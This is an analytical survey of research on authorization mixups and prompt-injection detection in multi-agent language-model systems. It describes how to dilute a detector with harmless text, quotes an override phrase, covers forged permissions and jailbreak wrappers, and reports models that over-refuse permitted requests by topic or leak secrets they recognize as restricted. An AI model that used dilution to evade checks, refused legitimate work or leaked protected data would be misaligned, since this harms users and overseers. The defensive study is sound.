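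The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, even when they picked the wrong ones. They were also answering sentence by sentence, so having a model list the restricted parts does not prevent dilution if it still reads the whole message at once. Indirect wording made harmful sentences harder to detect. In a separate test on single sentences, Qwen2.5 found 89% of explicit hate speech but only 69% of implicit hate speech. The experiment is limited because it used small models and lists of random, unrelated sentences.

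Coherent text may hide the restricted part of a message better than a random list does. *Confidently Wrong* compared harmless prose with meaningless padding, using up to 600 characters of surrounding text, about the length of a short email. At 600 characters, the ProtectAI v2 detector gave the same instructions an average score of 0.007 in coherent prose and 0.600 in padding.

Changing the threshold did not fix that detector. Many harmless documents scored so high that keeping false alarms to 1% meant raising the threshold from 0.028 to 1.0, the top of the scale. At that threshold, the detector missed at least 98% of the instructions hidden in documents. The study's other detectors, from Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 family, scored the instructions near zero with or without surrounding text, so there was hardly any signal for that text to dilute.

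Heimann and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure. They scored each injected instruction alone, then inserted it into 60 contracts and counted how often the guard flagged the result, excluding contracts it had flagged without the instruction. Four of the instructions used the blunt style of a typical attack, such as "Ignore all previous instructions." ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four alone, but only 2% of the contracts with those three inserted. PIGuard flagged all four alone and 54% of the contracts. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two of the four alone, but 90% of the contracts that included them.

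Five other instructions were written like contract clauses. Excluding the guards that flagged nearly everything, most guards missed a majority of these even when each instruction appeared on its own. Checking each part of a message separately would not have helped these guards, because their difficulty was recognizing the instruction in the first place. A guard has the same problem if it doesn't recognize that "the second floor will be quiet after March" is about layoffs.

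Larger models did much better on the same material. Heimann and colleagues also prompted two of Anthropic's general-purpose models to look for planted text, again chunk by chunk. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the unaltered contracts and gave contracts with planted instructions higher scores than the originals in every comparison. Dilution therefore depends heavily on the detector and isn't inevitable when text is mixed. It was worst for small classifiers that developers choose because they take little compute to run on every message.

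### Weighted pooling

Averaging can hide a signal that a different way of combining the scores can recover. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, appended harmless sentences to harmful requests and tested a probe on the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. The probe, which averaged over the tokens of each request, caught 81% of the requests with four added sentences, 30% with six, and 6% with eight. The share of attacks that succeeded rose to 90%.

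The simpler of the two remedies they found was to move the threshold. The probe's scores in this experiment can be positive or negative, and the original threshold was 0. Adding eight harmless sentences lowered the average score of a harmful request from 7.86 to −3.8, but purely harmless requests averaged −23.69. A threshold of −18, which allowed 1% false alarms, caught every harmful request even with 256 added sentences. As in the five-topic example, adding harmless text can lower the average only as far as that text's own score. Moving the threshold works when mixed and harmless texts still score differently, which was not the case for ProtectAI v2 in *Confidently Wrong*. It could also fail if an attacker found filler with an extremely low score.

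The other remedy was a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more:

score = Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼ,  where *w*ⱼ = exp(τ*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(τ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and τ sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. If τ is 0, every token has equal weight and the result is the ordinary average. As τ grows, the result approaches the maximum. For the five topics with scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives 0.23 at τ = 0 and 0.91 at τ = 5.

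In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, the weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, far above its threshold of 6 at the same 1% rate of false alarms. They also used an automated search to find endings that would lower the ordinary average. With those endings attached, the original probe caught none of the requests, while the weighted version and the plain maximum both caught all of them. A further search aimed at the weighted version failed to get past it.

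They call the weighted score immune to dilution by construction, which is slightly too strong. In the five-topic example at τ = 5, raising the number of harmless topics from four to 100 lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.48. Their probe avoided this in practice because it scored harmful and harmless tokens so far apart that even 256 harmless sentences carried almost no weight.

A more serious limitation is that they always added the harmless text after the harmful request. In a model like Falcon-Mamba, the activations for a token depend only on what comes before it, so the added text could not change the scores of the harmful tokens. In an authorization mixup, the restricted sentence may come after several paragraphs about opening hours. If that earlier text lowers the restricted sentence's score, there is no high score left for a weighted average or a maximum to pick up.

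## How well language models apply permissions to mixed content

A large language model that reads the whole message might check permissions better than a small classifier. It needs no training examples of layoff news, because an operator can instruct it not to let the scheduling agent learn about staffing changes. If a draft includes "the second floor will be quiet after March," the model has to recognize that the sentence is about the layoffs, work out that the recipient isn't allowed to know about them, and keep the sentence out of the reply.

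Testing these tasks separately helps because each failure has a different remedy. A better detector won't help if the model already identifies the layoffs as secret but mentions them anyway. Most published tests cover the second task, usually with a single request that is either entirely permitted or entirely forbidden.

### Applying the rule for this requester

The second task is convenient to test on databases because an ordinary program can work out the right answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used two standard collections of plain-English questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with different permissions. One role could open every table but see only some of the columns. The model received the question, the structure of the database and the user's permissions, and had to either write a query in SQL, the usual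 database language, or refuse.

A question counted as permitted only if the user could see every table and column needed to answer it. This rule applies the join to questions. If someone who may see employees' names but not their salaries asks for both, the correct response is to refuse the whole question, including the names. The collections can include such mixed questions, but the researchers didn't score them separately.

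The tests, published in October 2025, covered GPT-4o-mini and three small open models: Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden questions the model refused, and a perfect score is 1. On the harder BIRD questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

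Longer policies lowered the scores. A pair of GPT-4o-mini models, one writing the query and the other checking it, scored 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters and 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that false permits rose from 5.5% to 33%. But they also report a recall of 0.97 for refusals with the long policies, which would mean the pair let through less than 3% of the forbidden questions. One of these figures seems to be mislabeled, so it is unclear whether the long policies caused leaks or only needless refusals.

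A request that mixes harmless topics, such as hours and holidays, with a sensitive one, such as layoffs, calls for a partial answer. In OrgAccess, a 2025 data set of invented employee requests, the correct answer can be "full," "partial" or "rejected." When Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on it, the F1 score for "partial" was between 0.03 and 0.05, whether one, three or five permissions applied at once. The model rarely chose "partial" and tended to reject instead. Splitting the work between two models raised the F1 score for "partial" to between 0.06 and 0.17, still far below the roughly 0.6 for rejections.

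This is the only one of these benchmarks with a category for mixed requests, but the result comes from one small model released in 2024. The researchers note that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, had also struggled when several rules interacted. The category is also narrow. Their instructions for the second model allowed "partial" only when the user met the core conditions but fell short on location or collaboration, so a request that included the layoffs might have counted as rejected. Choosing the word "partial" is also easier than writing a partial reply. *Contextual Candour* (2026) approaches the writing task by training models to match the level of detail to the requester's authorization.

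Another option is to train the permissions into the model. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (July 2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues did this for invented organizations with 20 roles. They trained six small classifiers, which output only a verdict, and six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each test case paired one role with one instruction, so the tests did not include mixed content.

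The models were more likely to grant a forbidden request than to deny a permitted one. On invented company requests, Llama 3.1 8B granted 25.2% of the forbidden ones and denied 2.0% of the permitted ones. When the researchers trained it to write the answer instead of a verdict, it granted 31.2% and denied 5.3%. The most accurate model on their other data set, which they adapted from general instructions, granted 18.9% and denied 4.7%. The models denied nearly every request from a role that didn't exist in the organization. They had more trouble when real roles asked for something outside their permissions, and the Llama classifier caught only 75% of those requests. The scheduling agent would belong to this harder group, since it is a legitimate part of the system.

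Newer and larger models more often make the opposite mistake. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 135 pairs of office scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request and documents but differ in one fact about authorization, such as whether the user's session includes permission for personnel files. A model passes only if it carries out the request in the authorized scenario and refuses it in the other, so a model that always refuses scores zero. Each scenario tests a single action, so this study doesn't cover mixing either.

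Without any authorization information, which is how four existing agent systems run, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs. With a label showing who wrote each document and a list of what the session allowed, they passed 49%. Almost all of the gain came from refusing more unauthorized requests. The refusal rate for these rose from 40% to 86%, while the share of authorized requests the models completed stayed between 61% and 63%. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones.

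Some of those failures came from the test's limits, such as a cap of five turns. But in 22% of the 500 failures that Siu and colleagues examined, the model refused because the material was sensitive, giving a reason such as "this is HR data" without citing any permission. A model that refuses by topic would keep the layoffs from the scheduling agent, but it would also keep the salary bands from department heads, who are allowed to see them.

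### Knowing that something is secret and including it anyway

A model can correctly judge what it may share and still leak private information. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured both judgment and action on the same 493 cases from an existing benchmark, PrivacyLens. In one case, a therapist asks an agent to email a colleague about therapy methods. The therapist's notes cover both the methods and a patient's sessions, and the agent should use only the material on methods. There is no attacker, but the agent must write one message while it can see both permitted and forbidden material. Of all these tests, this is the closest to the disclosure form of a mixup.

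In figures from September 2025, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.0% of the time when the researchers asked it directly about the sensitive information. When it had to write the message, it leaked in 33.1% of cases, despite an instruction to be discreet. The other seven models and variants leaked in 27% to 43% of cases, but the paper doesn't give their results on the direct questions. Those questions make recognition a little easier, because they point the model to the sensitive item, which it has to notice unprompted during the task. In the leaks that the researchers read, the model's written reasoning usually dealt only with finishing the task and didn't mention privacy.

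Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that makes the model do the first two tasks explicitly before it writes. The model lists each piece of information that the reply might pass on, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and the conditions for sharing it. It then marks yes or no for whether each piece may be shared, and writes the reply without the pieces marked no. The list follows contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit its context.

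| Model | Leaks with an instruction to be discreet | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness out of 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68, 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 37.5% | 15.9% | 2.65, 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69, 2.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 2.64, 2.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58, 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69, 2.63 |

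The reduction was over 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly 75% for GPT-4o, and 39% for the small Qwen model, although Wang and colleagues put it at over 75% across models. Helpfulness fell only slightly, so the models weren't avoiding leaks by saying nothing. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary applications, also counts an agent as successful only if it shares some information and withholds the rest.

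DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks give some idea of which task fails. In 18, it listed the sensitive item but judged it fine to share. In 11, it judged the item correctly but included it anyway, and in 3 it missed the item. The other 4 were probably scoring errors. In a separate run, the researchers told GPT-4o exactly which item to leave out, so it didn't have to find or judge anything. It still leaked the item in 4.3% of cases, about 21 of the 493.

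A refusal can also leak protected information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials, across nine model configurations, in which the model already had a protected value in its context and received a request designed to extract it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. Similarly, Klisura and colleagues found that Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, found that the reasoning some models write before answering often contained the confidential text, which matters if other agents can read that reasoning.

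### When the attacker writes what the check reads

A program that compares clearance 1 with level 3 gives the same answer regardless of the message's wording. But any language model doing this check reads the policy and the message as one text, so anyone who writes part of the message can try to change the answer, however accurate the model is on ordinary messages.

The simplest attack is to claim authority falsely. Almheiri and colleagues added misleading openings to forbidden requests, such as a claim to be the chief executive. Their Llama 3.2 3B classifier resisted 70% of these, and 87% after training on similar examples. Siu and colleagues told ten models that only the labels outside the documents were valid, then planted forged source labels and permissions inside the documents. The models followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of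 15 false permissions. The forgeries were simple, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular model might do better.

Hostile text can also make a check too strict. In August 2025, Sam and colleagues published tests with 500 scenarios in which a model had to reveal a confidential fact to users who gave the right password and withhold it from everyone else. On plain requests, GPT-4o, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 models withheld the fact from at least 99.8% of users without the password, but failed to give it to 5% to 17% of users who had it. When the researchers wrapped the requests in a standard text that urges the model to ignore its restrictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the fact from only 40% of users without the password. GPT-4o still withheld it from all of them, but answered only 38% of users with a valid password, down from 83%. The wrapping made no difference for o3.

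A pure mixup contains no forged permissions or commands, so these rates don't apply to it. Still, its harmless topics can supply a pretext for the sensitive question, as the trip planning did for the insurance number in ConVerse. A check that reads the request also reads the pretext and may accept it.

### A separate model that sees only the policy and the output

One answer to the objection is to have a second model check the proposed output, given only that output and the policy. In the request form of a mixup, this removes most of the attacker's influence, because the victim writes the reply and the second model never reads the request. It would see that an insurance number was being sent to a travel agent, but not the pretext for asking. To influence the second model, the attacker would have to get the victim to repeat persuasive text in the reply.

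The protection is weaker in the disclosure form because the second model has to read the output it judges. An attacker that has taken over the sending agent can write that output, and one that has planted a memo can influence it.

The two-model arrangement in Klisura and colleagues' tests is close to this design. The second model received the SQL query, the user and the policy, but not the original question. On BIRD, the check raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.70 to 0.85 and Mistral 7B's from 0.55 to 0.82, though Mistral's gain came with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The score depended heavily on the choice of checker. For queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote on Spider, it was 0.88 when the same model checked them and 0.68 when Llama 3.1 did.

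These gains show better judgment on ordinary questions, but the tests included no attacker, so they didn't measure resistance to manipulation. A SQL query is also much easier to check than a paragraph of prose, because it names the columns it uses.

Wang and colleagues tried a separate check on prose. Before sending an email, an agent had to submit the draft to a tool running PrivacyChecker and revise it if the tool found a leak. In tests with pairs of agents running OpenAI's o3, this lowered the leak rate from 24.3% to 8.7%. Putting the same instructions in the agent's own prompt lowered it to 6.7%. The two results differ by only about three cases out of about 150, so separating the check made no clear difference. *PiSAs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with PrivacyChecker applied to every response that one agent sends another.

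Wang and colleagues' test also had no attacker. The tool received the policy, the draft and a record of the agent's actions, which could include text from emails the agent had opened. An attacker who had written one of those emails might therefore have been able to get text into the tool's input.

But without that record, the model can't catch the sentence about the quiet second floor, because it needs to know which team works there and when the team is leaving. If the model has this secret information, its explanations for blocking a message could leak it.

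Other rules depend on where a request came from. In one of Siu and colleagues' scenarios, the agent receives a memo containing a request to email a list of client contacts. The agent should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. The outgoing email is identical in both cases, so a check limited to the email cannot apply the rule.

A second model that reads the whole output is still vulnerable to dilution. If it can only approve or block, it must either let a mixed message through, leaking the sensitive part, or withhold all of it. It also cannot supply a permitted answer that the first model failed to give. Siu and colleagues calculated how their ten models would do if a perfect check blocked every unauthorized action. The share of pairs passed would rise only from 49% to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out 37% of the requests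 they should have accepted.

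## AgentSafe: the paper that named the attack, its defense and its test

AgentSafe relies less on a language model's judgment than the checks in the previous tests did. It mostly compares permission levels and similarity scores, and uses a language model to confirm identities and review stored messages. Mao and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it that July. The paper introduces the term "authorization mixup" and contains what appears to be the only published test of the attack. AgentSafe did much better in that test than a system without it, but the equations that define AgentSafe don't explain why.

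### ThreatSieve and HierarCache

AgentSafe has two components. ThreatSieve controls which agents may send messages to which, and HierarCache controls what happens to a message in the recipient's memory.

ThreatSieve first compares the two agents' permission levels and allows a message only if the sender's level is at least as high as the recipient's. It then reads the sender's identity from a field in the message, has a language model list every identity that appears in the text, and accepts the message only if all of these identities are authentic. That should stop an attacker who claims to be the head of personnel. It is unclear how the check treats people whom a message only mentions.

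HierarCache divides each agent's memory into one layer per sensitivity level, plus the junk store. It files a message under its level if

level(sender) ≥ level(message)  and  D(message) = 1

and otherwise sends it to the junk store, which plays no part in later tasks. D is the content test. The system has an "instruction library," a list of criteria in ordinary language, and scores how similar the message is to each one. D equals 1 only if every score is above a threshold θ. Mao and colleagues give neither the criteria nor the threshold.

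A language model also periodically rereads the stored messages and moves false information to the junk store. Mao and colleagues tested this review only against attacks on memory, where it raised the defense rate by 5 to 12 percentage points.

### A mixed message on its way through

Suppose the scheduling agent, at level 1, asks the personnel agent, at level 3, about the hours, the holidays and the layoffs, and the personnel agent answers all three questions.

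| Check | The question (from level 1 to level 3) | The answer (from level 3 to level 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the two agents | Fails, since 1 < 3 | Passes, since 3 ≥ 1 |
| Identities | Passes | Passes |
| Sender's level against the message's level | Passes if the message counts as level 1, fails if it counts as level 3 | Passes either way |
| Similarity to every criterion | Unknown | Unknown |
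| Periodic review | Nothing false to find | Nothing false to find |

Comparing the agents' levels stops the question, but only because it stops every message from a lower level to a higher one. The scheduling agent couldn't even ask for the office hours. Mao and colleagues define an agent's level as its level "with other agents," so they may mean that it depends on the relationship, as it does in their data. Two coworkers would then have the same level, and the rule would allow every message between them. On either reading, the rule treats a mixed question and a harmless one the same way.

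The secret is in the answer, which passes both level comparisons. Both use the sender's level, and the personnel agent has clearance for all the information it holds. Neither compares the content with the recipient's clearance.

An appendix to the paper does have a rule that makes this comparison. An agent may transfer a stored item only if the system authorizes it to communicate with the recipient on the current task and the item's level is no higher than the recipient's maximum. If the personnel agent had stored the hours, the holidays and the layoffs as separate items, this rule would let it send the first two but not the third. But the personnel agent writes its answer as new text instead of passing on stored items, and the step-by-step algorithm in another appendix leaves the rule out.

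A message also gets only one level, regardless of how many topics it covers. The algorithm assigns a level to each agent but has no step that assigns one to a message, and Mao and colleagues don't explain how a message on several topics would get its level. Their code might show how. They write that it is on GitHub, but the paper's listing page doesn't link to it, and no repository appears in web searches.

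The level assigned to the personnel agent's answer affects only where HierarCache stores it. Level 1 puts the information about the layoffs in the least protected layer, while level 3 restricts access to the hours and holidays along with the layoffs.

The remaining check, the content test, accepts a message only if it resembles every criterion, whereas the embedding check described earlier blocks a message that resembles a forbidden topic. Mixing topics could therefore work against the attacker, because each added topic tends to pull the message's vector away from any single criterion, which makes the message more likely to end up in the junk store. An honest newsletter on five topics would also be more likely to end up there.

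Matching every criterion is also difficult if the criteria differ much from each other. Suppose there are *n* criteria whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the similarity measure is the cosine. The squares of the message's similarities to them can add up to at most 1, so all *n* similarities can exceed θ only if

*n* < 1/θ²

With a threshold of 0.5, no message could satisfy more than three such criteria. Real criteria would overlap, which raises that limit, but the library still has to be short or repetitive, or the threshold has to be low.

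Similarity is also a doubtful way to test whether a message obeys a rule. For example, the criterion "Messages must not reveal planned layoffs" is about layoffs, so a message that reveals them would probably score as more similar to it than a message about office hours. The test would then accept the leak and reject the harmless message. We can't tell whether AgentSafe has this problem without seeing its criteria.

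### The test

Mao and colleagues built two data sets because existing ones didn't combine relationships between people with information at several levels of privacy. Their main experiment had six ordinary agents and one attacker, and they recorded the results at intervals from 5 to 50 turns of conversation.

The Relationship and Information of Human data set (RIOH) simulates social life. Each agent represents an invented person whose information is divided into four categories, for family, friends, colleagues and strangers. For example, Nathaniel Carter's family information includes his mother's health problems, and his friend information includes the fact that he is seeing someone new. A separate list gives the relationship between each pair of people, so the system can look up that Olivia Mitchell is his colleague.

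The Whole Company Employee Information data set (WCEI) does the same for a workplace, with categories for managers, close colleagues, colleagues and external partners. Oliver James's manager may know that he has beaten his sales targets by 15% and is worried about the lack of mentorship programs. An external partner may know only things like the company's plans for a networking event.

These data are convenient for studying mixups because every item already has a category, so a researcher knows which parts of a mixed answer the recipient may see. But they represent privacy less realistically. If the four categories form a hierarchy, Nathaniel's family may hear everything his colleagues may, including the possible layoffs in his department, which his employer might not want shared with them.

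For the mixup attack, a language model or a person judged whether the target's output contained traces of the private information. The defense rate is the share of attacks that failed.

| Turn | RIOH without AgentSafe | RIOH with AgentSafe | WCEI without AgentSafe | WCEI with AgentSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.3% | 85.9% | 52.5% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 46.9% | 83.3% | 46.3% | 85.0% |
| 15 | 48.9% | 85.0% | 53.3% | 84.5% |
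| 20 | 46.3% | 83.5% | 45.6% | 86.3% |
| 25 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 53.9% | 82.4% |
| 30 | 45.6% | 85.7% | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| 35 | 50.0% | 86.9% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| 40 | 55.6% | 78.1% | 44.4% | 86.3% |
| 45 | 53.5% | 81.3% | 48.7% | 77.1% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 82.5% | 46.0% | 82.5% |

AgentSafe raised the average defense rate across the ten measurements from 51% to 83% on RIOH and from 50% to 83% on WCEI. About half of the attacks succeeded without AgentSafe, and about one in six succeeded with it.

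Mao and colleagues don't state the number of attempts, but nine of the ten rates without AgentSafe at turns 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are multiples of 1/160 after rounding, which suggests 160 attempts for each rate. If those attempts were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The changes from one turn to the next may therefore be chance, but the average gap of more than 30 points between the two systems is too large to be chance.

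Conversation length made little difference to mixups, which need only one message and so may gain little from a longer conversation. By contrast, AgentSafe's defense rate on RIOH against the attack through an intermediary fell from 81% at turn 5 to 55% at turn 50.

### Mixup was the least successful attack without a defense

Without AgentSafe, mixups failed more often than any of the other three attacks in the experiment. The defense rate was at least 44% against mixups and at most 38% against the others. The most useful comparison is with the attack through an intermediary, which also tries to extract private information. Defense rates against it were between 14% and 34%, so it succeeded about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half for mixups.

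Mixing a restricted question with harmless ones therefore wasn't especially effective in this experiment. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing, because the two attacks also differ in whom the attacker asks and how. A baseline that asked the restricted question alone, with everything else unchanged, would isolate it, but the paper doesn't include one.

It is also unclear what stopped half of the mixups when there was no defense. The target may have noticed the sensitive topic and answered only the rest, which is the ideal response. It may also have refused everything, or revealed the secret in words that the judge didn't recognize. Mao and colleagues don't publish the agents' prompts, so we can't tell whether the undefended agents knew who was allowed to hear what. If the agents didn't know, their 50% defense rate is a poor measure of their judgment.

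In their abstract, Mao and colleagues report defense rates above 80%. The mixup results fit this claim, with 17 of the 20 AgentSafe rates above 80%. But for the attack through an intermediary, only 2 of the 20 rates were above 80%.

### Which part of AgentSafe stopped the mixups?

Mao and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing one component at a time to see how much each contributed, but they did not report a separate result for mixups. Their results group mixups with the attack through an intermediary as "topology-based attacks," meaning attacks that exploit the connections and permissions between agents.

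The ablation figures appear to come from the intermediary attack alone. At turns 10 to 50, the full system's defense rates are 73%, 65%, 60%, 58% and 55%, the same as its rates against the intermediary attack on RIOH. Its rates against the mixup attack at those turns are between 78% and 86%.

For the attack through an intermediary, the average defense rate was 23% with neither component, 32% with HierarCache alone, 50% with ThreatSieve alone and 62% with both. Against attacks on memory, HierarCache alone did better than ThreatSieve alone, at 80% compared with 46%. The components' contributions vary so much between attacks that neither result is a good guide to how they would perform against mixups.

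The design allows at least three explanations for the improvement against mixups:

- ThreatSieve blocked messages from lower-level agents to higher-level ones. This would stop the attacker's question, along with every legitimate question in the same direction.
- HierarCache's content test sent mixed questions to the junk store. The harmless parts would go there too.
- The layers of memory kept the secret from the target while it was answering. In an appendix on computing costs, Mao and colleagues mention that an agent needs only the stored information within the accepted security levels. If the personnel agent could read only its level 1 memories while replying to the scheduling agent, it could give the hours and the holidays but would have no layoff plan to leak.

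Only the last of these would solve the mixup problem. The other two stop the attack by discarding permitted information. The defense rate doesn't separate the three, because an attack counts as defeated in each case.

The paper's one worked example fits the second explanation best. Alice wants to learn about a conflict over credit for a project, which Michael has been handling discreetly. She tells William that she has been dealing with such a conflict herself, adds that Michael has been involved in some key discussions, and asks whether Michael has been taking a lot of initiative lately. William says he is unsure. According to Mao and colleagues, the system detected Alice's intention and put her question in the junk store.

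Alice surrounds the sensitive subject with friendly office talk, but she asks William about a third person, so this looks more like the attack through an intermediary than a pure mixup. The example doesn't show whether William knew anything he could have leaked or which criterion Alice's question failed, and the equations don't detect intentions as such. If she had also asked when the next team meeting was, that question would presumably have gone to the junk store too, and she would have gotten no answer.

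### Wrongly blocked messages and other gaps

Mao and colleagues don't measure over-refusal, so a system that blocked every message would have a defense rate of 100%, though it would score zero under Zhang and colleagues' rule. A rate of 83% could come from a system that answers the harmless questions and withholds the secrets, or from one that discards most mixed messages.

The AgentSafe paper reports that its defense cut the number of tokens the agents used by 60% under topology-based attacks and 75% under attacks on memory. It presents this as an efficiency gain from filtering out useless or harmful text. But discarding useful text would also save tokens, so evaluating this claim requires knowing how much permitted information still reached the agents.

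The experiment could have tested this with its data sets. Each item has a category and each pair of people has a relationship, so a short program could check every item's category against the relationship and give the target only the permitted items before it wrote its reply. That would have been a natural part-level check to compare with AgentSafe. The categories could also have been used to measure what share of the permitted items reached the recipient. The experiment did neither, and compared AgentSafe only with having no defense.

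Other experiments in the paper measure the cosine similarity between an agent's output and the private information, where a lower number is supposed to mean a better defense. After five rounds of topology-based attacks, the similarity for Llama 3.2 was 0.44 with AgentSafe and 0.56 without it. AgentSafe also lowered the similarity in all 28 combinations of system size (4 to 10 agents) and network shape (chain, cycle, tree or complete network), though the reduction ranged from 0.02 to 0.38.

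The consistency is encouraging, but these results don't separate mixups from other attacks, and similarity is a poor measure of leakage. "I can't discuss the layoffs in Nathaniel's department" reveals little but could score fairly high because it is on the same subject as the secret. A leak worded differently from the secret might score lower. Mao and colleagues don't report the similarity for an output that leaks nothing, so 0.44 could mean a partial leak or none.

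The experiments also used old models: Llama 3.2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024 or earlier. The main results aren't labeled by model. The newer models that Siu and colleagues tested refused most unauthorized requests when given clear information about permissions, so the rate without a defense could be quite different today.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated data in a controlled environment. They say AgentSafe still needs testing with unpredictable users and with "ambiguous demarcation of security boundaries," which is a central difficulty with mixed messages.

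### Later tests of AgentSafe

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the mixup result or a critique of the test. No other paper seems to use the term "authorization mixup". At least two groups have compared their own defenses with AgentSafe, but against different attacks.

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a malicious agent's influence spreads through a group. Its results for AgentSafe depended heavily on the attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after three rounds of communication.

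| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defense | GPT-4o-mini, AgentSafe | Qwen3-235B, no defense | Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 55.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Injected prompts, academic questions | 41.0% | 35.4% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Injected prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 31.3% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
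| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 24.3% | 44.0% | 47.7% |

AgentSafe was very effective against misuse of tools but made little difference against most of the injected prompts, which tried to mislead the agents into wrong answers. This is unsurprising, because sensitivity levels protect secrets, and a wrong answer to a quiz question isn't secret. The results for poisoned memory are more concerning, since protecting memory is one of AgentSafe's main purposes. It helped GPT-4o-mini somewhat but didn't help Qwen3-235B. The attack differed from the memory attacks that Mao and colleagues used, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that AgentSafe's benefits may not carry over from one attack or model to another.

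Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, tested debates in which three of eight agents tried to steer the group toward wrong answers. AgentSafe classified agents as honest or malicious with 74% to 79% accuracy, and their own system did so with 86% to 92%. But they describe AgentSafe as "prompt-based safety guidelines" under which agents verify reasoning steps and cross-check each other's work. The original AgentSafe compares permission levels, checks identities and divides memory into layers, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how well it works.

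Newer tests of authorization between agents leave mixups out as well. MasDrift, by Xu and colleagues, includes no attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) covers five families of attack: impersonating the sender, altering a request, altering the terms of an authorization, delegating without permission, and reusing old requests or authorizations. These attacks tamper with security information that a program can verify, such as a signature, a maximum amount or an expiry date. A mixup can leave all of that information intact, because the restricted topic is in the message's text.

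## Checking each part and releasing only what the recipient may see

Unlike Mao and colleagues' data sets, a message in ordinary prose doesn't come divided into items with known categories. A part-level check has to find the parts first, then decide whether the recipient may see each one.

### The procedure

1. Divide the message into parts. A part can be a topic, a sentence or a single value, such as an account number.
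2. Find the sensitivity level of each part.
3. Look up whether this recipient may have it.
4. If so, pass the part unchanged. If not, remove it or rewrite it so that only permitted content remains.
5. Put the remaining parts back together and send the result.

Suppose the personnel agent drafts this reply: "The office is open from nine to six. It closes on the first Monday in May. The second-floor team leaves at the end of March."

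| Part | Level | To the scheduling agent (clearance 1) | To the head of personnel's agent (clearance 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Holiday | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Layoffs | 3 | Remove | Pass |

The scheduling agent receives the two sentences it needs and nothing about the layoffs. In the notation of the attack formula, the check releases every topic *t*ₙ for which α(*t*ₙ) ≤ α(*i*, *j*). The highest level among the released topics is therefore within the recipient's clearance, so the shortened message would also pass a perfect message-level check. Adding harmless topics does not help the attacker as long as the check divides the message correctly and gets the levels right.

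Parts that can be neither kept as they are nor removed entirely need to be rewritten. For example, "From April the office opens at ten, since the second-floor team will be gone" should become "From April the office opens at ten." Li and colleagues propose giving less detail, masking names and paraphrasing, but they report no experiments, whereas two studies from October 2026 do.

### ReCoNS

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a check called ReCoNS, which intercepts what an agent writes before another agent, a tool or a shared memory receives it. It works in three steps: detect, decide and transform. It looks for protected values, such as a patient's name or a legal strategy, rather than whole topics.

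The detector uses pattern matching for things like phone numbers, a model that recognizes names and similar entities, and a language model for information with no fixed form, such as a lawsuit mentioned in passing. For messages between agents and reads from shared memory, which identify a recipient, ReCoNS then decides whether that recipient may see each value the detector finds. For everything else, including tool calls and logs, it applies a rule based on the type of information, regardless of who will see it.

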